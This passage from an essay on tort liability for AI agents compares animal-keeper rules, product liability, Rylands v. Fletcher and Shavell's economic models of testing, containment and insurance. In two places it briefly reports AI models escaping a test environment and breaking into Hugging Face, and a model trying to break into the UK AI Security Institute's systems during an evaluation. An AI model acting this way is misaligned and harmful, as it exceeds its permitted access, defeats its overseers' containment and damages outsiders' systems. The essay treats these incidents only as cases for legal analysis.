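Respondeat superior also requires the employee to have done something wrong. Courts judge negligence by comparing the employee with a reasonable person, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they could do the same for an agent. Courts might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once most doctors rely on the model, courts would be comparing the model with itself. A household assistant that runs every device in a home and burns the home down has no obvious human counterpart. Lior calls her proposal strict liability, and it is strict for the employer, but it is less strict than the rule for tigers, which doesn't require courts to decide whether the animal behaved reasonably.

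Product liability focuses on the company that makes and sells the agent. That company can be liable for some defects without proof of negligence, and it is usually best able to correct them. Lior objects that the three recognized kinds of defect suit AI badly. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, but most AI systems that do harm match their design. To prove a design defect, the victim must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the existing system. A company can avoid most claims for failure to warn by attaching a long list of warnings.

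Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries, by contrast, that product liability could become too strict. Developers often write safety aims as things to prevent, such as "do not crash". If any departure from the developer's intention counts as a malfunction, every crash is a malfunction, however careful the design. The developer would then be strictly liable because it had installed an imperfect safeguard. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

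Product liability has gaps as well. Ramakrishnan notes that it applies only to things a company has sold or distributed, so it does not cover harm from a model that a laboratory runs internally or that a thief has copied. It also does little to settle whether deployers should be strictly liable. A company that uses an agent to answer its mail has not sold anyone a product, so a person harmed by the agent would need another ground for suing the company.

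### Blasting, reservoirs and delegated care

The law on abnormally dangerous activities does reach users. It makes people strictly liable for carrying on an uncommon activity that stays highly risky even when done with reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that AI companies' own account of their models fits this description, because the companies report that the models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards against this are bound to be imperfect. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for the harm. Judges and juries would then not have to work through current research to decide what care was reasonable. Porcaro concedes that such a claim might fail, because courts have traditionally used the category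 for risks of injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money.

Another obstacle is that the activity must be uncommon. netwars' *The railway and the balloon* reports a comparison by the legal scholars Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo of how nineteenth-century American law treated balloons and railways. Balloonists were strictly liable for crashing into someone's yard because nobody could fully control a balloon. Railways disrupted far more lives but were more predictable, and their owners paid only for negligence. AI agents seem to be as hard to predict as balloons and may become as common as railways. Ramakrishnan expects even highly dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it steadily harder to call their development uncommon.

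He also thinks that courts would struggle to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided might qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. These models differ in how much risk they create, which courts already weigh under negligence. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users, strictly liable for abnormal danger. If they treated AI the same way, the burden would fall mainly on deployers.

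An older English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, comes closer to the problem of containment. A mill owner named Rylands built a reservoir over disused mineshafts. Nobody knew that the shafts had been poorly filled and led to Fletcher's mine, which the water flooded. Fletcher won without showing that Rylands knew of the connection. Lord Blackburn said that people who bring onto their land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril. The public was alarmed about reservoirs when the case reached the courts, after two others had burst and killed more than 300 people.

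UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) applies this rule to a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Later English cases require that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not the way it came about. For an escaped agent, this would require that the company could have foreseen a break-in, even if it did not know of the software flaw that made one possible.

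According to the article, there is a case for extending *Rylands* to AI, since victims may be unable to prove what went wrong inside the system, but such an extension is unlikely. English courts now treat the rule as a branch of nuisance that covers isolated escapes from land. Most of the reported AI incidents could also support a negligence claim, so the courts have little reason to create a new kind of claim. The comparison with an escape also suits only some agents. A model that breaks out of a test environment has escaped, but most deployers, like Andrew, deliberately let their agents onto the internet.

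Tilley's case for strict liability does not depend on extreme danger. In her account, tort law requires people to look out for one another, which means noticing who is nearby, understanding the situation and adjusting in time. Someone who hands this work to a thing that cannot do it wrongs the people that thing injures, even if the decision was reasonable and the risk was low. She would therefore apply negligence to technology that assists a person, such as a car that helps its driver, and strict liability to technology that replaces one, such as a driverless car. By the same reasoning, a deployer who approves each of an agent's steps would be liable only for negligence, while one who leaves it to work overnight would be strictly liable.

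Tilley extends the idea to dogs, arguing that a guard dog calls for strict liability because it replaces a human guard, whereas a companion dog replaces nobody's work. This may explain parts of the common law, but dog-bite statutes like California's treat guard dogs and companion dogs alike. Her argument about AI also depends on the premise that a machine, once in operation, cannot take account of context or adapt. That is true of dynamite but less true of agents that check their results and revise their plans, as Yao describes them, even though they often judge a situation badly. Tilley could answer that an agent's adjustments are still not human care, but she would then be objecting to what the machine is rather than to anything it fails to do.

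### The case against a special rule

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes strict liability as a general rule for AI harms. He argues that AI activities vary too much for one rule to cover both an exercise treadmill and a demolition robot. Negligence and product liability have long worked for new technologies, and legislatures can write special rules for uses that might cause a catastrophe. He also maintains that no current theory of tort law could justify strict liability for AI alongside different rules for everything else.

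Tilley's theory is consistent with this last claim because it does not single out AI. It also covers dynamite and reservoirs, and it leaves AI that merely assists people under negligence. Animal law likewise varies by the kind of animal, making the keeper of a tiger strictly liable but not the keeper of a butterfly. Henderson's arguments are therefore strong against one strict rule for all AI but weaker against strict liability for particular kinds of agents.

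Ramakrishnan would change the law of negligence for developers in two ways. The first would fill the gap that the parrot example shows. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things, such as fraud, that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This is justified partly because a developer makes the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires an employee. New York's highest court has already allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank that should have known one of its employees might commit fraud, even though the victim's loss was purely financial.

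The second change makes negligence easier to prove. If a victim shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already allow a similar inference in some accidents that rarely happen without carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests for a malfunction, including whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, and whether it violated clear public expectations of safety.

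A developer also could not avoid liability by saying that nobody could have predicted the behavior. On Ramakrishnan's reading of the law, releasing a model that may act dangerously in unpredictable ways can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended against a claim about dangerous behavior by arguing that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

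These changes would bring negligence close to strict liability when an agent plainly misbehaves, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. A careful developer could still avoid liability, however. The proposal is also mainly about developers, so the gym customer might have a better claim against Anthropic, but not necessarily the claim against Andrew that strict liability for keepers would provide.

Other scholars would vary the rule by type of harm, as Abraham and Sharkey (2026) do in *Untangling AI Liability*. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks who can reduce the risk that remains after precautions and who can insure against it. He finds that strict liability fails this test for financial advice. The remaining risk is a fall in the markets, which hurts many clients at once and which an AI adviser can neither prevent nor insure against. Similar questions could separate an agent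 that books gym classes from one that administers a hospital's computers. The law could then classify agents roughly as it classifies animals as wild or domestic, but based on the agent's job instead of its nature.

### Who the keeper is in four arrangements

A strict liability rule must also specify who pays. Under the Restatement, a breeder who has sold a puppy is not strictly liable for its later bites, because the breeder no longer owns or possesses it. The owner and keeper are usually the same person, but they can be different parties, as when Nelson left his dog Mugsey at a kennel.

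The developer of an AI model can fill all three roles at once. It makes the model, often keeps ownership of it, and may keep running it after customers start using it. The table shows how control changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who sets the agent's tools and limits | Closest roles in animal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab tests its own model | The lab | The lab | The lab is breeder, owner and keeper |
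| A firm rents a model through an interface | The developer or its cloud provider | Mostly the firm | Developer and firm share the keeping |
| A user runs downloaded weights | The user | The user | The user is keeper, the developer a breeder |
| An outside evaluator hosts a test | The evaluator or the developer | Mostly the evaluator | The evaluator resembles a kennel |

The keeper is easiest to identify when a developer is testing its own models. When the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, no customer had chosen their task or tools. OpenAI had trained the models and was responsible for the test environment that failed to contain them. Any version of keeper-style strict liability would make OpenAI pay for the harm. Product liability might not, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not supplied them to anyone for that purpose.

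When a firm rents a model through an interface, the firm controls what the agent can access, while the developer can update the model and monitor its use. Nelson escaped strict liability to the kennel worker, Priebe, because he had given up all control of his dog, Mugsey. A developer that still runs the model retains some control, which is an argument for treating both companies as keepers. Porcaro's proposal to hold host and user jointly liable has much the same result. A company such as Cursor, which builds an agent on another company's model, may be a third keeper.

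A user who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can no longer correct the model or switch it off, and is much like a breeder who has sold an animal. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not responsible when he later commits a wrong while working for someone else. The developer could still be liable for negligence if it published the weights without trying to train the model against harmful outputs. Ramakrishnan is less sure that the developer should be liable if someone else removed the model's safeguards. Victims may also be unable to show which model harmed them, because the developer has no record of how people use a downloaded copy. A rule based only on control would thus release developers from strict liability for the models they can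 no longer recall.

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes on their own computers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to break into the institute's systems during a test of the model's hacking skills. The institute was both a keeper and the intended victim, as Priebe was at her kennel. If courts followed her case, an evaluator in this position could not hold the developer strictly liable merely for owning the model, but it would have a claim if the developer knew, or should have known, of a dangerous tendency and failed to warn the evaluator.

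The harder question is who should compensate an outsider if the model gets out. A rule based on possession would make the evaluator pay, although the evaluator did not create the danger and may be a small nonprofit. Ramakrishnan suggests that the law might exempt nonprofit safety testers from liability entirely and hold some other participants liable only for gross negligence. Courts can make such distinctions within negligence law, but a strict-liability statute would need an explicit exception or a provision that keeps the developer liable for a model it has sent out for testing.

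### Joint liability and indemnity

When an agent has two keepers, the law can hold them jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can collect the full amount from either. Suppose an agent causes a loss of $100,000, and a court considers the developer 30 percent responsible and the deployer 70 percent. The victim can demand all $100,000 from the developer, which can then claim $70,000 from the deployer, known as a claim for contribution. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss, whereas the victim would receive only $30,000 if each party were liable just for its own share.

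Indemnity is a right to full reimbursement, and it often comes from a contract. The deployer might have promised to reimburse the developer for any claim arising from its use of the model, and would then owe the full $100,000. Or the developer might have promised to indemnify its customers. The contract does not bind the victim, who can still sue either keeper, but it determines which keeper finally pays, if the one that made the promise has the money. A large firm may be able to negotiate these terms, but an individual user normally has to accept what the developer offers.

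Under strict liability, the two keepers may still argue over fault when they divide the loss, such as whether the developer should have found the dangerous tendency in testing or whether the deployer gave the agent more access than its task required. Yao's interaction logs could help resolve these disputes, since they record what the user authorized and where the agent departed from it. But the victim can be paid before the companies settle the matter, and does not have to obtain or understand the logs.

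## What economic theory predicts about testing and containment

Economists treat a liability rule as a price on accidents and ask how someone who wants to keep costs low would respond. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of this theory. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he assumed that courts make no mistakes, lawsuits cost nothing, and injurers (the people or companies that may cause harm) consider only their average costs. Real litigation is not like this, but the assumptions show what each rule would do at its best.

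### How much care each rule produces

In the accident model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm H. The total expected cost is

x + p(x)H

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose an agent could destroy $1m worth of other people's data. The yearly chance of this loss is 10 percent if the deployer spends nothing on monitoring the agent, 4 percent if it spends $20,000 a year, and 3 percent if it spends $40,000 a year.

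| Monitoring | Expected harm | Total cost | Deployer's cost under strict liability | Deployer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for both the monitoring and any harm, so its own cost equals the total cost and it spends $20,000 on monitoring. Under negligence, courts that know these figures will require $20,000 of monitoring. A deployer owes victims nothing if it spends that much but must pay for the harm if it spends less, so it again spends $20,000. Victims then bear the remaining $40,000 of expected harm. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) traces this result to 1973.

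Negligence requires better-informed courts, however. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine the best level of care and how much care the defendant took. If a court wrongly required $40,000 of monitoring, the deployer would comply, wasting $10,000, because falling short would cost it at least $60,000. Courts also cannot observe every kind of care, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or, with agents, how attentively employees read the alerts. Injurers have little reason under negligence to take precautions that courts cannot observe, but under strict liability they benefit from anything that prevents an accident.

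### How many agents to run

Shavell's main addition in 1980 was the level of activity, meaning how often someone does the risky thing at all. Let z be the number of agents a deployer runs and b(z) what they are worth to it. The best number maximizes

b(z) − z(x + p(x)H)

so the last agent should be worth at least its monitoring plus the harm it can still be expected to cause. In the example that is $60,000 a year. A strictly liable deployer faces exactly this cost. A deployer under negligence faces only the $20,000, since it owes nothing once it has monitored properly. It will therefore run an agent that earns $50,000 a year, even though everyone together loses $10,000 by it.

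In Shavell's example, motorists who are liable only for negligence drive carefully but too much, sometimes on a whim, because they do not pay for the accidents that careful driving fails to prevent. If taxi companies were strictly liable, fares would rise to cover those accidents and people would take fewer taxis. A court could in theory find it negligent to drive too many miles or run too many agents. But it would have to know what each trip or agent was worth to the defendant, and courts mostly judge only how carefully people act.

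The activity argument also bears on the requirement that an abnormally dangerous activity be uncommon, which is a legal obstacle to putting AI in that category. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop this requirement. The accident model does not depend on how common an activity is. If each careful deployment still causes some harm, a million deployments cause more than ten do, so the excess deployment that negligence permits is a bigger problem when deployment is common.

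The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, like the gym customer, because a firm's own customers can take their business elsewhere. In another of Shavell's examples, diners who know how likely each restaurant is to poison them avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants stay clean even if they owe no damages. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, and the dirty ones stay in business.

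Deployers who must pay for the harm their agents cause have a reason to choose safer models. If deployers can tell which models are safer, developers gain by testing, and one test by a developer can replace thousands of identical tests by deployers. If deployers know only how dangerous models are on average, making deployers liable puts little pressure on developers, which is a reason to make developers liable as well.

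### Why a company might prefer not to know

The analysis so far applies to a deployer that knows how dangerous its agent is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied injurers who must first decide whether to investigate the risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report that he showed strict liability leads these injurers to acquire the right amount of information. The injurer pays for the investigation and for all the harm, so it investigates when what it learns is likely to save more, by improving its choice of care, than the investigation costs. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider an injurer's efforts to learn about the risk as well as the care it took.

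A liability rule that depends on actual knowledge discourages testing. Under a pure one-bite rule, which ignores what the keeper should have known, a deployer that has never tested its agent owes nothing for the first harm. If a test reveals a danger, the deployer becomes liable for whatever harm follows, which can cost it far more than the test itself.

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. A company wants to put an agent to work and knows only that one agent in ten of this kind is dangerous. A dangerous agent left uncontained will cause outsiders a loss of $10m. Containment costs $0.5m and cuts the chance of that loss to 10 percent. A test costs $0.1m and always shows whether the agent is dangerous. The company can do one of three things, with these total expected costs:

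- do nothing: 0.1 × $10m = $1.0m;
- contain every agent: $0.5m + 0.1 × 0.1 × $10m = $0.6m;
- test, then contain the agent only if it is dangerous: $0.1m + 0.1 × ($0.5m + 0.1 × $10m) = $0.25m.

The share of each total that the company pays depends on the liability rule. The figures in the negligence column below apply if courts require a company to either test its agent or contain it.

| Company's choice | Strict liability | Pure one-bite rule | Negligence with a duty to test |
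|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.0m | $0 | $1.0m |
| Contain every agent | $0.6m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Test, contain if dangerous | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.15m |

The company tests under strict liability because testing is the cheapest option both for it and for everyone together. It also tests under negligence, but pays only $0.15m. Victims bear the other $0.1m, the expected loss from dangerous agents that escape containment. Under the pure one-bite rule, the company does nothing, and victims bear the full $1.0m. It would not test even if the test were free, because once it knew the result, it would expect to pay $0.15m for containment and damages.

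After the first accident, the company has scienter, meaning it knows the agent is dangerous, and it will contain or withdraw the agent. But it learns of the danger only after someone has been harmed, when the test would have revealed it beforehand.

Whether strict liability leads to testing depends on how good the test is. If the test missed half of the dangerous agents, testing would cost $0.675m on average, and a strictly liable company would skip it and contain every agent for $0.6m. Strict liability favors whichever option has the lowest total cost, which may be containment for an agent that misbehaves only rarely.

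### What "should have known" repairs

Where the one-bite rule also covers dangers that a keeper should have known about, as in New York, a company that doesn't test may still be liable. Let q be the chance that a court would decide, after an accident, that the company should have discovered the danger. Not testing then has an expected cost to the company of q × $1.0m. The company will test if q is above 25 percent under the one-bite rule, where testing costs it $0.25m, or above 15 percent under negligence, where testing costs it $0.15m. With these figures, testing can be worthwhile for the company even if courts miss most cases of deliberate ignorance.

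Victims may be unable to prove negligence when a kind of harm is new. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. If nobody in the industry tests for a danger, the victim has no such standard to cite. The victim also has to show what a test would have found, which is hard if the developer has since updated the model. And courts can more easily see whether a company tested than whether it tested well, so a company may choose a cheap test that is likely to find nothing, particularly if a victim could later use the records of a better one in court. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the company tested well enough or what a better test would have found.

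A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that an injurer who learns how much care the law requires, and takes it, escapes liability even for the accidents that still happen. The information can then be worth more to the injurer than to society. For AI agents, whose dangers are still poorly understood, too little testing seems more likely than too much.

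Insurance can discourage testing under either rule. A company that buys insurance before testing pays a premium based on the average agent's risk. If it tests first, it may discover that its own agent is dangerous and face much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may therefore prefer to buy insurance without testing, even under strict liability and even if the information is free.

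### When the company cannot pay

Suppose the company in the example has only $1m. The dangerous agent still causes a $10m loss, but the company can lose at most $1m. Under strict liability, the expected cost to the company of doing nothing is 0.1 × $1m = $0.1m. The expected cost of testing is $0.1m + 0.1 × ($0.5m + 0.1 × $1m) = $0.16m. So the company does nothing, and victims can expect to lose $1.0m and recover a tenth of it.

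*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives a general analysis of how injurers behave when they can't pay for all the harm they cause. An injurer, even a wealthy one, takes too little care if its assets y are less than the harm H, because it minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)H, where x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of harm. It may also take up activities that it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

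Negligence gives a company with limited money slightly more reason to test than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. In the example, a company tests under negligence if it has more than $1.5m and under strict liability if it has more than about $1.67m. A company with $1m would not test under either rule. For very large harms, the choice between the two rules may matter less than whether the defendant can pay.

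Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by paying out their profits to shareholders, or by running each agent through a separate company that has almost no money.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If an injurer with $30,000 might owe $100,000, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. In the example, an insurer that broke even would charge $1.0m to cover an untested agent, but only $0.1m if the policy required the company to test the agent and contain it if dangerous. Including the test and the expected cost of containment, the company would pay $0.25m, the same as a rich company would pay under strict liability without insurance.

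Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can check what its customers do. If it cannot, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and a fully insured company gains nothing by testing. Compulsory coverage could then lead to less care than no insurance, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. Shavell notes that safety devices are easier to verify than behavior. An insurer might therefore find it easier to confirm that an agent cannot reach a payment system than that employees review the agent's actions properly.

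Compulsory insurance also excludes companies that cannot pay the premium in advance, including some whose agents would do more good than harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that only companies with enough assets may take part. In the example, a minimum of about $1.7m is enough to make strictly liable companies test, although the possible loss is $10m. But this rule also excludes small companies. It does better than compulsory insurance only when insurers cannot observe how much care companies take, because insurance then weakens the incentive to take care, and the asset rule avoids this for companies that meet it.

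The law could also make a richer party share the liability. The joint liability described in the previous section would do this for AI agents, where the richer party would usually be the developer. Shavell's condition is that the richer party must be able to influence the injurer's behavior. A developer that hosts the model can do so by refusing to serve deployers who ignore its safety requirements, but not if it has published the weights.

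Regulators could also require tests directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Regulation does not depend on what a company can afford to pay after an accident. But the regulator has to know which tests to require, and a company that has passed them still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may run too many agents.

### Untraced losses and catastrophes

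A company with ample assets may also escape payment because nobody connects it with the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a victim whose bank login details are stolen and who never learns that the criminal used AI. In the example of the $10m loss, a rich company under strict liability tests only if it expects to pay for more than one in six of the losses its agents cause. If it expects to pay for one in ten, a court could restore its incentive to test by ordering it to pay ten times the harm whenever it is held liable. The amount beyond the victim's loss is a form of punitive damages.

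The same device might help with catastrophes that no company could pay for and no insurer would fully cover. Suppose a developer has $10bn, and a flaw creates a 1 in 100 chance each year that it causes a $10m accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it causes a $100bn catastrophe. The developer could pay for the accident, but the catastrophe would leave $90bn unpaid, so the developer can ignore an expected $9m of harm a year. If a court added $900m to the $10m whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer's expected payments would rise by the missing $9m a year, and it would have a reason to fix the flaw before a catastrophe happened.

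The arithmetic is simple, but a court would have to estimate the odds of something that had never happened. The method also works only if smaller accidents usually come first and the same precautions prevent both. If the precautions prevented only the smaller accidents, the developer would avoid punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change. Punitive damages also would not deter the company with $1m, which could not pay them.

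The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of investing in precautions. In the accident model, managers take every precaution that the expected cost of an accident justifies, even when its chance is 1 in 10,000. If Ball is right, the model overstates the effect of liability on very rare events.

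### Innovation and benefits nobody pays for

Ball's larger worry is that exposing software makers to tort claims, which they have mostly avoided, could hurt innovation and end two decades of growth. American law has limited liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. Innovation and limited liability have often gone together, but these examples don't show which caused which. Lawmakers may have protected some of these technologies because they already looked valuable, and cars spread without such protection.

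In the accident model, strict liability stops only innovation that costs more than it is worth, as long as the deployer collects the agent's full value. If an agent earns $50,000 a year but costs $60,000 in monitoring and harm, losing it is an improvement. But an agent that repairs flaws in free software may also save strangers money that the deployer never collects. If those savings were $30,000 a year, the same agent would be worth $80,000 in total and should run. A strictly liable deployer would still switch it off, because the $50,000 in earnings wouldn't cover the $60,000 in costs, while a deployer liable only for negligence would keep it running.

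Defenders of strict liability can answer that the government should pay directly, through subsidies or prizes, for benefits that deployers don't capture. A negligence rule also subsidizes deployers, but at victims' expense. That subsidy is largest for the agents that do the most harm despite reasonable care, which are not necessarily the ones with the largest uncaptured benefits. But governments rarely know how large those benefits are, so the objection to strict liability still has some force for agents that do research or repair public infrastructure. It has much less force for an agent that books fitness classes, because nearly all the benefit goes to its user.

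Ball suggests giving companies immunity if they follow best practices set by the industry or a standards body. In the accident model, this would work like negligence with a published standard of care. Companies would have a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to look for dangers it leaves out. Ball would rather make developers immune from tort claims and have them agree by contract with their business customers on who bears which risks, with some provision for outsiders. A reader objected that the main dispute is about injured outsiders, who have no contract with the developer.

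### Victims who take less care

Victims can prevent some accidents too. If a business like the gym could always recover its full losses from whoever ran the agent, it would have less reason to fix the flaws in its booking system. In the simplest version of the model, victims who can count on full compensation take no care.

The usual answer is to reduce or deny compensation to careless victims. Section 25 of the Restatement reduces it. In Shavell's model, denying it altogether restores the right level of care on both sides, provided that courts set the standard for victims correctly. To do so, they need some of the same hard-to-get information that a negligence rule requires. The gym customer could have done nothing about the flaw, so this defense would matter mainly when the victim is a business that runs its own systems.

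Defenses based on a victim's carelessness do not limit how much victims engage in a risky activity. Motorists drive too much under negligence, while careful pedestrians walk too much under strict liability because someone else pays if a car hits them. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm can correct both problems, since each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whose activity matters more to limit. With AI agents it is probably the deployers', because a company can start a thousand more copies in an afternoon, while few people would join more waitlists just because an agent's owner would pay for a lost place.

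## Experiments and field studies of strict liability in other fields

The accident model predicts that injurers will take equal care under strict liability and negligence, at least when courts set the standard of care correctly, and that injurers who cannot pay for the harm will take too little care. Economists have tested both predictions in experiments with students, and they have followed companies through changes in liability for toxic waste, workplace injuries and medical implants. None of this work involves AI companies, so applying it to them requires further argument.

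### Laboratory experiments

In a typical experiment, subjects receive some money and decide how much of it to spend on preventing an accident. A random draw determines whether the accident happens, and the liability rule determines who loses money if it does.

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), subjects chose from a wide range of care levels over 35 rounds. Under negligence, they kept to the legal standard as long as it was close to the best level of care, and their choices hardly changed. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care early on and too little in the last rounds. Their choices may have drifted because they had to work out how much care to take, without a legal standard to follow. A company with a new kind of AI agent would face a harder version of the same task, because nobody could tell it the odds of an accident.

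No other person lost money when an accident happened in that experiment. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added a real victim in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany, nearly all of whom earned a place in the main experiment by adding up numbers. Each pair of students had a potential injurer and a potential victim. The injurer began with 40 units of money and had a 5 percent chance of causing an accident in each of five rounds. Paying one unit reduced the chance to 1 percent for that round. If an accident happened, the victim lost all their money.

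Each student faced only one rule. Under strict liability, injurers had to compensate the victim up to the amount of money they had. Under negligence, they owed this compensation only if they had not paid for safety in that round. A third group faced no liability. The model predicts that injurers will always pay for safety under either liability rule and never pay for it without liability.

| Rule | Predicted rate of paying for safety | Actual rate | Resulting chance of an accident per round |
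|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | about 3.0% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | about 2.4% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | about 2.2% |

Liability therefore made accidents rarer, but by much less than the predicted fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. The difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough to be due to chance. This supports the prediction that the two rules lead people to take equal care, although Kornhauser and Schotter's subjects had behaved differently under them.

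Students without liability had nothing to gain by paying for a stranger's safety, yet on average they did so half of the time. All the students chose before learning whether they would be the injurer or the victim, which may have made them more considerate. Students who described themselves as selfish were less likely to pay for safety when there was no liability. Under either liability rule, students' descriptions of themselves did not predict whether they paid. If companies behave more like the selfish students than like the average one, liability could change their behavior more than the averages in the table imply.

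Angelova and colleagues also varied whether injurers could pay for the whole loss. The victim had 30 units in half of the sessions, which an injurer could always repay, and 50 units in the other half, which an injurer could never fully repay. Ability to pay made no significant difference. Under strict liability, students paid for safety 68 percent of the time when they could cover the loss and 64 percent when they could not.

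That result is weak evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because the injurers were not poor enough for it to arise. Safety cost one unit and lowered the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth buying for anyone with at least 25 units to lose, and injurers always had at least 35. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, did find that insolvency led to too little spending on safety. In their experiment, two firms jointly caused a harm, as a developer and a deployer might, and either might be unable to pay its share. The better rule for dividing liability depended on the firms' relative solvency.

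*Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) reports an experiment in which subjects chose between actions that could benefit them at a stranger's expense. Some subjects faced no law, some faced strict liability, and some faced a negligence rule under which they paid only if the harm exceeded their gain. Enforcement was perfect for some subjects and too weak to deter a selfish person for others. Both rules made subjects more considerate of strangers, and strict liability appeared to have a somewhat larger effect. People may therefore respond to what a legal duty implies about proper behavior as well as to the damages they would owe.

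Managers may respond differently. The students in Jena earned an average of €8.65 for about an hour, and in the sessions where they could cover the loss, the right choice under strict liability was worth only about three cents a round, so they lost very little by choosing carelessly. A company facing a $10m claim has more reason to calculate, and it has lawyers, insurers and engineers to help. It can also do things the students could not, such as move its assets out of reach or settle a claim before trial.

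The Jena experiment also left out the parts of the theory that most favor strict liability. Students knew the exact chance of an accident and how much safety would reduce it, so they had nothing to investigate. They could not choose how many risky activities to take on, and under negligence the experimenters always knew whether a student had paid for safety. An experiment about AI agents would have to let subjects buy a test that might reveal a danger, and vary whether the law penalized them for knowing the result.

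### Toxic spills and small firms

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot observe how much a company spends on safety, so they count accidents. They can compare toxic waste accidents across American states because the states changed their liability rules at different times. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up the most dangerous sites, even without proof that they were careless. States have their own laws for other sites. Under these laws, 27 states had strict liability in 1987 and 40 had it by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence.

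*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 in states with and without strict liability. States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than expected for their amount of industry. At face value, this means that strict liability made companies less careful, but these states may instead have been better at reporting spills, or may have adopted strict liability because they already had a spill problem.

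Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, examined the last possibility, using the number of people injured in spills. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability again did worse, with more than twice as many injuries as other states. The gap shrank to about 40 percent when they allowed for lasting differences between states. They then replaced the actual law with an estimate of how likely each state was to have strict liability, based on its earlier spills and injuries, its industry, the education of its residents and other characteristics. This reversed the result. A state with strict liability could expect about half as many injuries as a similar state without it, though a general upward trend over the years offset part of the gain. Within the strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 10 percent in five years.

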